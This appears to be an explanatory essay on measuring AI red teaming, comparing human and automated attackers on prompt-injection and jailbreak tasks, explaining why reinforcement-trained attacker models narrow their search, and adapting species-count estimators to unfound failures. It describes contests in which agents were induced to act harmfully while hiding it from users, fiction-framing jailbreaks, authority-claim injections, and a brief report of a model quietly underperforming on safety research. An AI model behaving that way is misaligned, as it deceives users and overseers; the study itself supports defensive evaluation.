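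The researchers also had a commercial interest in the result. They work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, and Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists the company among sellers of red-teaming platforms. Dheekonda and colleagues, also from Dreadnode, later cited the gap as a reason to let AI agents run red teaming. Their argument goes well beyond the evidence, because the original study compared people who wrote programs with people who didn't.

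More importantly, the site's designers chose every goal in advance, as the organisers did at DEF CON. The study therefore measures how well people solve the problems they are given rather than their ability to discover failures.

In this study, two challenges that nobody solved by hand alone come closest to showing that manual work missed failures. About 17 people tried one of them by hand and failed, while nine of the 16 or so who used programs succeeded. Only about four people tried the other by hand, too few to show much. People solved a third challenge only by hand, but only about two had tried it with a program.

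### One algorithm against a crowd

Nasr and colleagues gave the same 29 prompt-injection scenarios to a search algorithm and to the participants in their online contest. The algorithm had a language model write attacks, scored them using the target's responses, and prompted the language model to improve on earlier attacks. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.

The algorithm broke 69% of the 29 scenarios, while the contestants together broke all of them. Only three people attempted every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, about two scenarios more than the algorithm, and the other two broke fewer than the algorithm.

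The collective result favours people because a scenario counted as broken if any contestant succeeded. If 200 people each have a 3% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.97^200, or 99.8%. An algorithm with a 69% chance on its only run looks weaker than this crowd, although it is 23 times as likely to succeed as any one member.

Nasr and colleagues expected the algorithm to do significantly better with several runs, because its results varied a lot between runs. If runs were independent, four runs would raise a 69% chance of success to 99%. They probably aren't independent, since every run may fail in some scenarios.

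Other differences favoured the algorithm. Contestants didn't know that a model might have a defence, while the algorithm received some defences' confidence scores and could use them to adjust its attacks. The algorithm also put similar effort into every scenario, whereas people worked harder on some than on others. Against one defended version of GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2% of people's submissions succeeded.

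The contestants broke about nine scenarios that the algorithm didn't, and the algorithm broke none that they had missed. Nasr and colleagues noticed "at a glance" that none of the algorithm's strategies were completely new to the literature or the internet. This informal impression suggests that the algorithm was mainly good at adapting known ideas. It doesn't suggest that people were more inventive, because they don't report a similar check of the contestants' attacks.

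### What people solved and models didn't

In Mulla and colleagues' study, people still wrote and ran the programs. Dawson, Mulla and colleagues (2025) tested in *AIRTBench* whether AI models could solve Crucible challenges on their own. They gave 12 models 70 challenges, some involving other kinds of AI system. The models could write and run code, and all but one had ten tries at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per try. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 43 challenges at least once.

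For 27 of the challenges, the paper also reports how many people succeeded. People solved all 27, and the models solved 21 or 22. The models' total is uncertain because the text says DeepSeek R1 solved a challenge that the results table shows as unsolved. The next table lists the challenges that were hardest for the models and one that very few people solved.

| Challenge | People who solved it | Models that solved it |
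|---|---|---|
| extractor2 | 99 of 444 | None |
| popcorn | 10 of 26 | None |
| brig1 | 5 of 90 | None |
| librarian | 4 of 17 | None |
| brig2 | 2 of 39 | None |
| probe | 9 of 29 | None or one |
| turtle | 4 of 69 | Three, each in one of ten runs |

In this comparison, models solved no challenge that people couldn't solve. Dreadnode designed the challenges for people and checked that people could solve them, so the comparison can reveal what models miss but not what people miss.

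The popcorn challenge also shows that attacks don't divide neatly into human and automated. In Mulla and colleagues' data, nobody solved it by hand, but half of the people who used a program did. No model solved it alone. The successful attackers were people using programs, whom Dawson and colleagues count as human.

Their claim that models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as people on hard challenges is also doubtful. Mulla and colleagues timed people from their first attempt to their success, including any breaks, so a person who left and solved the challenge a week later was recorded as taking a week. Dawson and colleagues' average times for people on the same site are similarly long, which suggests they also include breaks. For one easy challenge that 82% of people solved, the average was 41.6 hours.

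### Stronger attackers in 2026

The models in these studies were far weaker than today's. In the most detailed recent comparison, OpenAI's attacker model GPT‑Red broke GPT‑5.1 in 84% of scenarios from an earlier contest, compared with 13% for people. Nasr, who led the 2025 study in which people did better, also co-wrote the GPT‑Red paper.

In that paper, OpenAI also tested GPT‑5.5, a general-purpose model without GPT‑Red's special training. It did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without trying it on the target, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks. GPT‑Red did better still. Comparing the two models in the same setting gives good evidence that training improved the attacker, but the comparison with people is harder to interpret.

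The human attacks came from a contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. They usually had to make an agent do something harmful and keep its final answer from revealing this to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

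OpenAI's post about GPT‑Red describes the 13% as a share of scenarios, but its paper describes it as an average attack success rate. This matters because the contest's results depend heavily on how they are counted. Across all 13 models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Contestants could try an attack before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded.

Together, the contestants did much better than that. Dziemian and colleagues collected a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for any combination of model and scenario. The contestants must therefore have broken at least 298 of the combinations. There were at most 533, so they broke at least 56%. Unless GPT‑5.1 was much harder to attack than most of the other models, the 13% probably describes typical human attacks rather than the contestants' combined results.

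Most contestants weren't elite attackers. Dziemian and colleagues say that participants' experience varied and that a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the results. GPT‑Red may also have had better feedback. Its testing tool can show every action the target took, a judge's comments and the probabilities the target gave to its words. The comparison is fair only if OpenAI's copy of the contest also required attackers to hide the attack from the user.

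OpenAI warns in a footnote that the result doesn't mean GPT‑Red is universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it missed. GPT‑Red also had less training in attacks that use images, attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and jailbreaks that aim for forbidden content. Many of the failures that earlier red teams looked for come from these kinds of attack.

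Anthropic has reported a similar shift. Its automated system did better than human participants in all but one test and found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (October 2026). In a recent comparison involving ordinary hacking rather than attacks on AI models, teams using AI were faster, but the best human team solved more challenges (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*).

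Attacker models therefore now beat typical red teamers who are given a fixed goal, at least in attacks that use planted instructions. No 2026 study of attacks on AI models shows an attacker model beating the best people, or a large group working on the same target. NIST, the US standards agency, still calls human contests a key way to learn how defences will hold up against real attackers, who keep changing their methods.

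### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each must estimate its quantity accurately (measurement validity). A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but it doesn't make two rates comparable if they measure different things.

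Comparisons between people and programs often fail the first condition because they combine the attempts of each differently. For their collective result, Nasr and colleagues compare the success rate of a whole group of people with that of a single automated run. The next table shows what each study counted.

| Study | What counted for people | What counted for programs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
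| Mulla and colleagues | One user's manual work on a challenge | One user's work on a challenge with a program | Programs ahead, 69.5% to 47.6% |
| Nasr and colleagues, collective | Any contestant's success | One run of the algorithm | People ahead, 100% to 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues, individual | The best of three people | One run of the algorithm | Person ahead, 75% to 69% |
| Dawson and colleagues | Any of 10 to 768 users | Any run by any of 12 models | People ahead, 27 challenges to 21 or 22 |
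| OpenAI | Probably typical contest attacks | GPT‑Red's attacks after testing on the target | GPT‑Red ahead, 84% to 13% |

People did better than programs whenever a study pooled many people's efforts. In the other comparisons, programs did better except against the best of three people. Part of the apparent change between 2025 and 2026 may therefore come from how the studies counted successes. OpenAI could check this by publishing the share of GPT‑5.1 scenarios that at least one contestant broke.

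Pooling red teamers' results suits a developer who wants to know whether a public contest would break a defence, while an average is more useful to one deciding whether to hire another red teamer. In either case, the program's runs need to be pooled or averaged in the same way. For deciding how to spend a budget, the fairest comparison gives both sides the same amount of money and includes as many runs of the program as that money can buy.

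People and programs are also hard to test under the same working conditions. Feffer and colleagues found in their 2026 review that people usually work through simple interfaces and use judgement to work out a strategy from the context. Programs can work with any interface but need detailed instructions about attack methods. An exercise designed for one may disadvantage the other.

The studies of fixed tasks have better measurement validity. A secret string is easy to check, and Nasr and colleagues inspected their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring system. Judging harmful text is less reliable, and the errors may favour automated attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that attacks containing meaningless text may be more likely to produce confused answers, which judges sometimes count as successes. Some automated methods write such attacks, so their success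 rates may be too high even when the same judge scores both human and automated attacks.

Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming can provide an "existence proof", in which one example shows that a failure is possible. Similarly, one confirmed example would be enough to show that automated attacks can find failures that people have looked for and missed, so this question doesn't need a success rate. The best candidate is the new class of attack that an early version of GPT‑Red discovered, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT‑5.1. However, OpenAI says that other researchers independently discovered it at about the same time, so people were able to find it too.

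### The missing measure of overlap

To know whether programs find failures that people miss, researchers need to know how much the two sets of failures overlap. Two success rates only set limits on this. If people break a share h of the scenarios and a program breaks a share m, the share that both break lies between

max(0, h + m − 1) and min(h, m)

If OpenAI's figures of 13% for people and 84% for GPT‑Red are both shares of scenarios, the overlap could be anywhere from 0% to 13%. People would have added nothing to GPT‑Red's results if it broke every scenario that they broke, and they would have raised the total from 84% to 97% if it broke none of them.

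People broke every scenario in Nasr and colleagues' study, so automated attacks couldn't have broken any that people missed. They could still have found different types of failure, because two attackers can break the same scenario through different weaknesses. One weakness can also break many scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Their 8,648 successful attacks must therefore represent far fewer failure types, but they don't report how many.

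Large automated collections can also contain many copies of the same failure. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger collection may just repeat one attack, and reports on research in which training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

OpenAI trained GPT‑5.6 to resist GPT‑Red's attacks and then tested it with the human attacks from the contest. The model resisted all of them, apart from one that the judge had wrongly marked as a success. This indirectly suggests that people and GPT‑Red exploited many of the same weaknesses, at least for planted instructions. If the weaknesses had been entirely different, training against GPT‑Red's attacks would probably have given little protection from the human ones.

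It doesn't show that GPT‑Red had found everything people could find. The contestants wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't adapt them to GPT‑5.6, which also differed from its predecessors in other ways. In the later tests of GPT‑6 Astra, attacks from newer contests appeared to succeed more often than GPT‑Red's, so people were probably still finding some weaknesses that GPT‑Red missed.

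A direct comparison would give people and an attacker model the same target, equally open-ended instructions and the same budget. Judges would then sort the successful attacks by type of failure, without knowing whether a person or the attacker model wrote each one. The researchers would report how many types both found, how many only people found and how many only the attacker model found.

Researchers would also need to measure how much the results vary by chance, since two groups of similar people won't find exactly the same failures either. Suppose two such groups have 60% of their failure types in common. If people and the attacker model have 58% in common, adding the model widens the search about as much as adding a second group of people would. If they have only 20% in common, each finds many failures the other misses.

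## How automated attackers narrow their search, and how to widen it

Training usually makes an attacker model better at breaking its target, but it can also make the model's attacks more alike.

### Why rewarding success narrows the search

Several recent attacker models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same goal, and a judge scores each one. If attack i scores r_i, and the group's scores have mean r̄ and standard deviation σ, the attack gets the weight

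A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

Training then makes attacks with positive weights more likely and attacks with negative weights less likely.

Suppose the judge scores each attack in a group of 16 as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Eight attacks succeed with a familiar strategy and one succeeds with a new strategy. All nine get the same weight, about 0.88, so the new strategy gets no bonus for novelty, and the familiar one gets eight times as much reinforcement in total. If all 16 attacks succeed, every weight is zero and training does not push the attacker to try anything else.

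Small differences in success rate also compound during training. Suppose an attacker divides its attempts equally between a strategy that works 30% of the time and one that works 20% of the time, and each round of training changes their shares in proportion to those success rates. After ten rounds, the better strategy gets 98% of the attempts. The overall success rate has risen only from 25% to about 30%, but the attacker has almost stopped using the other strategy and will rarely find failures that only that strategy reveals. People also tend to reuse attacks that have worked, but training builds this tendency into the model.

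Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, observed this narrowing with AdvGRPO, a Microsoft method that can train an attacker alone or together with its target. They had a trained attacker write eight attacks on each test goal and found that it nearly always presented the harmful request as part of a work of fiction. They then tried two ways of keeping its word choice less predictable. One made almost no difference, and the other raised the average distance between the attacks' texts from 0.30 to 0.34 but lowered attack success by about ten percentage points. The extra variety was also superficial, because the attacker now sometimes mentioned a documentary or a training course but still placed the request in a harmless-looking scenario.

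Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker had lost variety in its strategies, which varying the wording can't restore. They base this on reading a sample of attacks rather than counting strategies.

Narrow attacks can also be poor training material for the target. Training against an AdvGRPO attacker cut one target model's rate of harmful responses from 19% to 5% on a standard set of harmful requests. On a separate collection of jailbreaks, the rate fell proportionally less, from 39% to 24%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may be the reason. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on attacks that clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

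### Three training runs

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, published in November 2026 by Tava, also of Microsoft, reports an attempt to reproduce the AdvGRPO result. Tava used the same Qwen model as the attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues had used in their diversity test, but a different target. In each of three runs, Tava updated the attacker 24 times and the target 12 times, and rewarded the attacker only for success.

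After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks on each of 26 harmful goals. Another model converted the attacks into numerical representations, and Tava averaged the distances between all pairs of attacks on the same goal. If d_b(u) is that average for goal b after u updates, the share of the initial diversity that remains is

Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
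| Diversity early in training | 141% | 166% | 101% |
| Diversity at the end | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Diversity at the end, for attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Goals on which the first attack succeeded, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals on which the first attack succeeded, at the end | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Attack success rose by 58 to 81 percentage points, while diversity fell by more than a third. In two runs diversity rose at first, so a developer who checked only the first few updates would have concluded that training was widening the search. Part of the later fall occurred because attacks got longer, and longer texts tend to score as more similar on this measure. Among attacks of similar length, diversity still fell, but by less.

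Tava decided before training to count a run as narrowed if the whole confidence interval for its diversity fell below 75% while its attacks still worked. All three runs met this test at the end, although none had at the two earlier checks. Tava chose when to stop after seeing readings already below 75%, which makes the final figures look somewhat more certain than they are. Tava also ran no comparison with a different reward or an unchanging target. The experiment therefore confirms that the narrowing happens, but the argument that the reward causes it is based mostly on how GRPO works.

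### What text distance leaves out

The diversity figure covers all valid attacks, including those that failed. Before training, only 20 of the attacker's 624 attacks succeeded, so most of the variety it later lost was among failed attacks. At least one of the eight attacks succeeded on 15% to 23% of the goals at the start, and on every goal by the end.

Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families of strategy. Fictional or hypothetical framing accounted for 14% of successes near the start of training and 63% near the end. The attacker had come to depend heavily on that family, but it also succeeded with more families than before. The untrained attacker's 20 successes came from three families and the 5,616 near the end came from at least six, though the larger sample explains some of that increase. The family labels came from the same numerical representations as the distances,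 and nobody checked them by hand.

Neither measure counts failure types. AdvGRPO's documentaries and training courses were different texts that exploited the same weakness. Nearly identical texts can also expose different failures, as when the medical red teamers changed only a patient's race. So we don't know whether the attacker in these runs covered fewer failure types at the end than at the beginning. To find out, a researcher would have to take the same number of attempts from each of several points in training and sort the successful ones by the weakness they exploited.

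### Reliable attackers and varied attackers

Developers sometimes want an attacker that succeeds every time and sometimes one that tries many different things. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, measured both reliability and variety in ordinary hacking rather than in attacks on AI models. Four AI models each made 100 attacks, of up to 25 steps each, on a deliberately vulnerable server with three known weaknesses. The table compares two of the four, both much weaker than the models of late 2026.

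| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that exploited all three weaknesses | 85 | 56 |
| Average share of the weaknesses exploited per run | 90% | 83% |
| Distinct paths in 100 runs | 48 | 98 |
| Average number of steps | 16 | 24 |
| Runs that tried a stolen password on another service | 0 | 49 |

Gemini was the better choice for checking whether the known weaknesses were still there. GPT-4o-mini rarely took the same path twice, but that doesn't mean it found more weaknesses. A path in this study is the order in which the model went through the stages of an attack, so two paths can lead to the same weakness. GPT-4o-mini's runs were also longer, which gave its paths more chances to differ. Across 100 runs, both models exploited all three weaknesses, and the study didn't count any others.

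The last row is better evidence for the value of variety. In about half of its runs, GPT-4o-mini tried a stolen password on a second service without being told to, which Gemini never did. Erdem can't tell whether the model itself or its longer runs caused this. On a server with unknown weaknesses, this behavior could matter more than a high success rate on known ones.

### Rewarding novelty

Researchers have long tried to counter the narrowing by rewarding attacks for being new as well as successful. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues had a model think up a wide range of goals, then trained an attacker to achieve them and rewarded attacks that differed from its earlier ones. *DiveR-CT* (2024) gave the attacker more freedom to vary its attacks while letting researchers control how often they succeeded.

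*Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* describes a stricter rule, under which the attacker gets no reward for a prompt it has already found. The rule depends on how people decide that two findings are the same. If it compares texts, the attacker can get the reward again by rewording an earlier prompt. *AutoPI* reports that attackers have raised their diversity scores by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant opening words.

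Developers of newer systems therefore try to reward new techniques. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind tests Gemini 4 with an attacker that it rewards for finding new ways of manipulating the model rather than new wordings. Google DeepMind hasn't published its list of techniques or the share the attacker covers, so outsiders can't judge how well this works. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a similar reward for AdvGRPO but haven't tested it.

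Another approach is to vary the target. OpenAI lists diversity among its goals for GPT‑Red because training on varied attacks makes better use of computing power. It trained GPT‑Red against a group of different defenders, so a trick that worked on only one of them earned little reward. *AutoPI* reports that GPT‑Red fell back on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. But a group of defenders helps less when one trick works on all of them, because that trick can still crowd out other attacks.

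Developers can also give the attacker strategies from outside. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a method from researchers at Capital One, a US bank, that adds a learning step to a pool of crowdsourced attack ingredients. An earlier method combined such ingredients at random. A pool like this keeps the attacker from being limited to the strategies it tends to generate, but it contains only ingredients that people have already thought of.

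### Filling a grid

Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, builds variety into the search. It uses a grid with categories of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other, and keeps the best attack found for each cell. Repeated successes in one cell fill only that cell, so the program has to search other cells to make progress.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid of 112 cells, one for each combination of 14 safety policy categories and eight languages. An attacker model writes 10,000 prompts for each cell. The cell counts as covered if more than 1,000 of them succeed and differ enough from one another in wording.

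That threshold works for comparing attackers but is poorly suited to finding rare failures. A cell with 900 different successes counts as uncovered, just like a cell with none, so a developer who saw only the overall score could mistake a real problem for a safe area. Hu and colleagues point out that a high score is also ambiguous, since it could come from a good attacker or an unsafe target.

Hu and colleagues also count the topics among the successful prompts in each cell and measure how closely the prompts resemble those of real users. These aims conflict. An attacker with a fixed budget can cover more cells by relying on a few strong strategies, but its attacks are then less varied. To limit this, they remove near-duplicates from the attacker's training data so that it also learns from less common successes. They suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, variety when producing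 training data, and realism when estimating how often users will encounter a failure.

People also have to choose the grid's axes. A grid of harms and languages can't reveal that a model fails only late in a long conversation, because none of its cells represents that. But each new axis multiplies the number of cells. If Hu and colleagues added the 34 attack techniques that *AutoPI* uses, their 112 cells would become 3,808, and 10,000 prompts per cell would come to about 38 million. An organiser therefore has to decide which axes are worth including, such as harms, languages, techniques or the simulated personas described earlier.

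### Reporting which techniques worked

A red team can also publish how many techniques worked, along with its success rate. *AutoPI* does this for prompt injections, using a list of 34 techniques. A technique counts as covered if it produces at least one success. The program writes attacks for every technique on the list, then revises the attacks that fail.

The researchers also ran a version of the program that only refined one strong attack supplied with the benchmark. With the same limit of 529 attempts per scenario, this version broke 67% of the scenarios and covered 20 techniques, while the version that went through the list broke 43% and covered 31. Only the search strategy differed, so this is good evidence that a change in strategy can raise the success rate while reducing coverage. A rival attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke 87% of the scenarios but covered only 21 techniques,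 and more than 99% of its successes included a false claim of authority.

*AutoPI* also cites the ASPIRE study, in which a search that kept improving attacks that worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. A search that always tried something new succeeded less often (40.0%) but found 81.

AutoPI's lead warrants some caution. The same researchers wrote the list of techniques, used it to direct their search and used it to score every attacker. To make the scoring fairer, they had a separate model label each successful attack and withheld the name of the program that wrote it. When they compared equal numbers of successes, AutoPI's lead over the best rival shrank, with AutoPI covering 22.9 techniques and the rival 20.4. On a second, much smaller benchmark, two rivals covered more techniques than AutoPI in samples of equal size. AutoPI stopped at its first success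 in each scenario, so it may have missed techniques that would have worked later.

A technique is a way of writing an attack, and several techniques may work because of the same weakness in the model. Counting techniques therefore reveals more about failure types than measuring text distance does, but it doesn't give the number of failure types. A new list of techniques could also change every score.

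An attacker also needs enough attempts at each technique. *AutoPI* reports that in Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique. The general attacker had evidently not exhausted that technique. A report should therefore give the number of attempts for each technique.

### Attacker models that refuse or do poor work

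Attacker models can also leave gaps in a search by refusing to make certain attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that reasoning models often recognised the task as adversarial and held back. Before it was trained as an attacker, one such model achieved none of the goals in one test set and 0.5% of those in another. After training, it achieved 79% and 71%.

Models that had lost their safety restrictions but had not been trained to attack succeeded on at most about a quarter of the goals when they could send only one prompt. A developer who uses such a model as the attacker may therefore conclude that the target is safe when the search was poor.

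The wording of the task may affect whether a model refuses. In Erdem's 400 runs, no model persisted in refusing, but the instructions described the task as an authorised security test, and the program repeated that description if a model refused at the start. Erdem tried no other wording. An earlier draft of the study had counted 91 error messages from overloaded servers as refusals by Claude. Records of a search therefore need to distinguish refusals, technical faults and failed attacks.

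Refusals are particularly misleading when they cluster in certain areas. Suppose a developer asks an attacker for 1,000 attacks in each of two areas, and none succeed. If the attacker wrote all 1,000 in the first area, the 95% upper limit on the success rate there is about 0.3%. If it refused 95% of the requests in the second, it made only 50 attempts, and the limit is about 6%. A table that shows "0 successes" for both areas hides this difference, and the second area may well be the more dangerous one.

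A developer can count open refusals, but an attacker model might also make a weak attempt and present it as its best. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. In areas where no attack succeeded, a developer could run a second attacker model from another company and have a person read a sample of the attacks to check that both models really tried.

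## Estimating the failures nobody found

A red team that has stopped finding new types of failure may have found nearly all of them, or it may keep looking in the same places. How often each type appears in the team's records is some evidence about which is true. If most types have turned up many times, that search probably has few left to find, but if many have turned up only once, there are probably others that haven't turned up yet. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and software engineers have borrowed it to estimate how many faults remain in a program.

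### The chance that the next failure is new

Suppose a red team has made 200 successful attacks, and judges have sorted them by failure type. Twelve of the attacks are the only ones of their type. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new type is 12/200, or 6%.

To see why, we can set one of the 200 attacks aside. Its type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199 if no other attack shares it, which is true of 12 of the 200. The next successful attack should have about the same chance of being a new type, provided the search continues in the same way. In general, the estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of types found exactly once and n is the number of successes. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter in the software testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, introduces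 it through the Enigma cipher machine.

At a 6% chance per success, the team can expect to need about 17 more successes to find a new type of failure. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, that means about 170 more attempts.

The estimate can be far off when the sample is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for independent samples. With probability 1 − γ, the estimate lies within

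1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true value. For 200 successes and 95% confidence, this margin is 36 percentage points, and shrinking it to five points takes more than 10,000 successes. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the usual error is much smaller, but a red team shouldn't treat 6% as a precise figure.

Good-Turing also doesn't give the number of types left. The 6% could belong to one fairly common type or to hundreds of very rare ones. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound on the number of unseen types,

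((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where f₂ is the number of types found exactly twice. If six types turned up twice, the formula puts the number of unseen types at 12 or more.

Both formulas estimate only what the same search would find if it continued. A failure type that the team never tries to trigger adds nothing to either estimate, however often the model fails in that way. An attacker model that has come to rely on fictional framing will produce few one-off types, so its narrow search will lead to a low Good-Turing estimate. Many of the conversations that users flagged in the STAR comparison concerned advice, which Anthropic's 2022 crowd rarely asked for. A Good-Turing estimate from that crowd's attacks would therefore give almost no weight to unseen failures in giving advice.

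### Two teams and their overlap

Ecologists count animals by trapping some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many marked animals turn up in a second round of trapping. Capture-recapture applies the same idea to two red teams. Suppose team A finds 40 failure types, team B finds 30, and 20 types are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's types. If it also found half of all the types there are, the total must be 60, since half of 60 is 30. In general,

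estimated total = (A's types × B's types) / shared types

The teams have found 50 different types between them (40 + 30 − 20), which leaves an estimated ten that neither found.

The weak point is the assumption that team B is as likely to find a type team A missed as one team A found. Suppose the teams think alike and have 28 types in common instead of 20. The estimated total falls to 40 × 30/28, or about 43, and together they have found 42. The search looks nearly complete, but if the model has 60 failure types, the teams have missed 18.

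An estimate based on the overlap between two teams' findings can be too low even when the teams don't influence each other, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 20 easy types of failure, which each team has a 90% chance of finding, and 40 hard types, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 22 types and the two teams share 16.6, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is then about 29. Together the teams have found about 27, so the estimate implies that they missed about 2 types, when they actually missed about 33.

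The estimate can also be too high. If an organiser sends the teams to different areas and they share only ten types, the estimated total is 120 instead of 60. False alarms also raise the estimate. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) describes how ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and create a "ghost", a nonexistent animal that nobody will catch again. Ghosts make each list longer without adding to the overlap. If ten of team B's 30 types are false alarms, the correct estimate is 40 × 20/20 = 40, not 60.

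False alarms on that scale are realistic. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an audit in which only 58% to 60% of a judge's "vulnerable" verdicts were right. Good-Turing has the same weakness, because a false alarm that fits no known type looks like a new type found once.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows how much the choice of lists matters. The problem there was to count the actions of AI agents that were missing from every log. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions, shut down and restarted the programs that pass on the logs, and compared the estimates with the true number of actions, which was between 316 and 353 per run. With two logs that lost records in the same outages, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average.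 Theodoro then treated those logs as one list and compared it with a record of the system's final state, which tended to miss different actions. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting them all as misses makes it 269 of 300.)

A red team could do something similar by pooling the failures found by teams that resemble each other and comparing them with those found by an attacker model or reported by users. But the second search must be as likely to find failures the first one missed as failures it found, which is hard to check. When Theodoro simulated a slight breach of this condition, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, and it was barely wider than before, so an analyst could not have noticed the problem from the result.

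### How the estimates fared in software

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, the first study, by Eick and colleagues, applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, but nobody knew the true number of defects. To check the method's estimates, Briand and colleagues later put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four requirements documents and had professionals inspect the documents. According to Theodoro's review of this work, the method fails when the inspectors' lists of defects are not independent. This problem affects inspectors with similar training, as it does red teams that think alike.

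Nobody can list all of a language model's real failures, but a developer could use Briand's design by training known failures into a copy of the model, letting red teams search it, and checking how accurate the estimates are. The planted failures might be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the results would be better evidence about the estimation method than about the model itself.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the species methods to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for faults. In the main experiments, a "species" was a path through the software's code. In a week-long test of an image library, the fuzzer found 4,944 paths in the first 12 hours, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. From these counts, Chao's formula gives an estimated total of about 6,400. After 24 hours the estimate had dropped to about 5,200.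 By the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the first estimate was too high and the second too low, though neither was wildly wrong.

Böhme then ran the fuzzer ten times on each of six programs, for 100 hours per run. For four programs, the average estimate came within 10% of the benchmark in the first 12 hours. The other two took 48 hours. However, the benchmark was based on the fuzzer's progress at 100 hours, not on a known total. For one of the two slower programs, the fuzzer had found an average of 5,071 paths after six hours, an estimated 57% of the total. That implies a total of just under 9,000 paths, but by 800 hours the fuzzer had found an average of 10,846.

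Sudden jumps caused some of the worst errors. In the week-long test, the number of paths seemed to level off at about 3,000 just before the six-hour mark, and then the fuzzer found many more in a short time. Such jumps can happen when part of a program runs only if the input contains one particular value, and the fuzzer eventually generates it. Red teaming may have similar plateaus. Anthropic's crowd in 2022 could have repeated its usual attacks for months and seen fewer and fewer new types, until somebody thought of role play.

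Estimation is also harder when a fuzzer learns during the test. The fuzzer in Böhme's experiments kept inputs that reached new code and built on them, so its chance of finding a given path changed. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias and proposes estimators that allow for it. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing estimators tend to underestimate the total, and that adaptive bias may be the reason. Attacker models that train as they go and people who improve with practice also break the assumption that the search stays the same.

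One attempt can also reveal several new things at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an invented example in which the 100th run of a program enters a new area and reaches more than a thousand new pieces of code. Good-Turing estimates a probability of 10.21, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one item seen in no other run. Three of the 100 runs do, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of Good-Turing's. Red teams need the same correction if one conversation can reveal several failures, as in the South Korean study of stereotypes.

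### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

A developer about to release a product mainly wants to know what will happen to its users. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) addresses this by applying the same fraction, f₁/n, to test users' encounters with defects. Here n is the number of encounters, and f₁ is the number of defects encountered only once. If 1,000 encounters include ten defects seen only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter involves an undiscovered defect is 1%.

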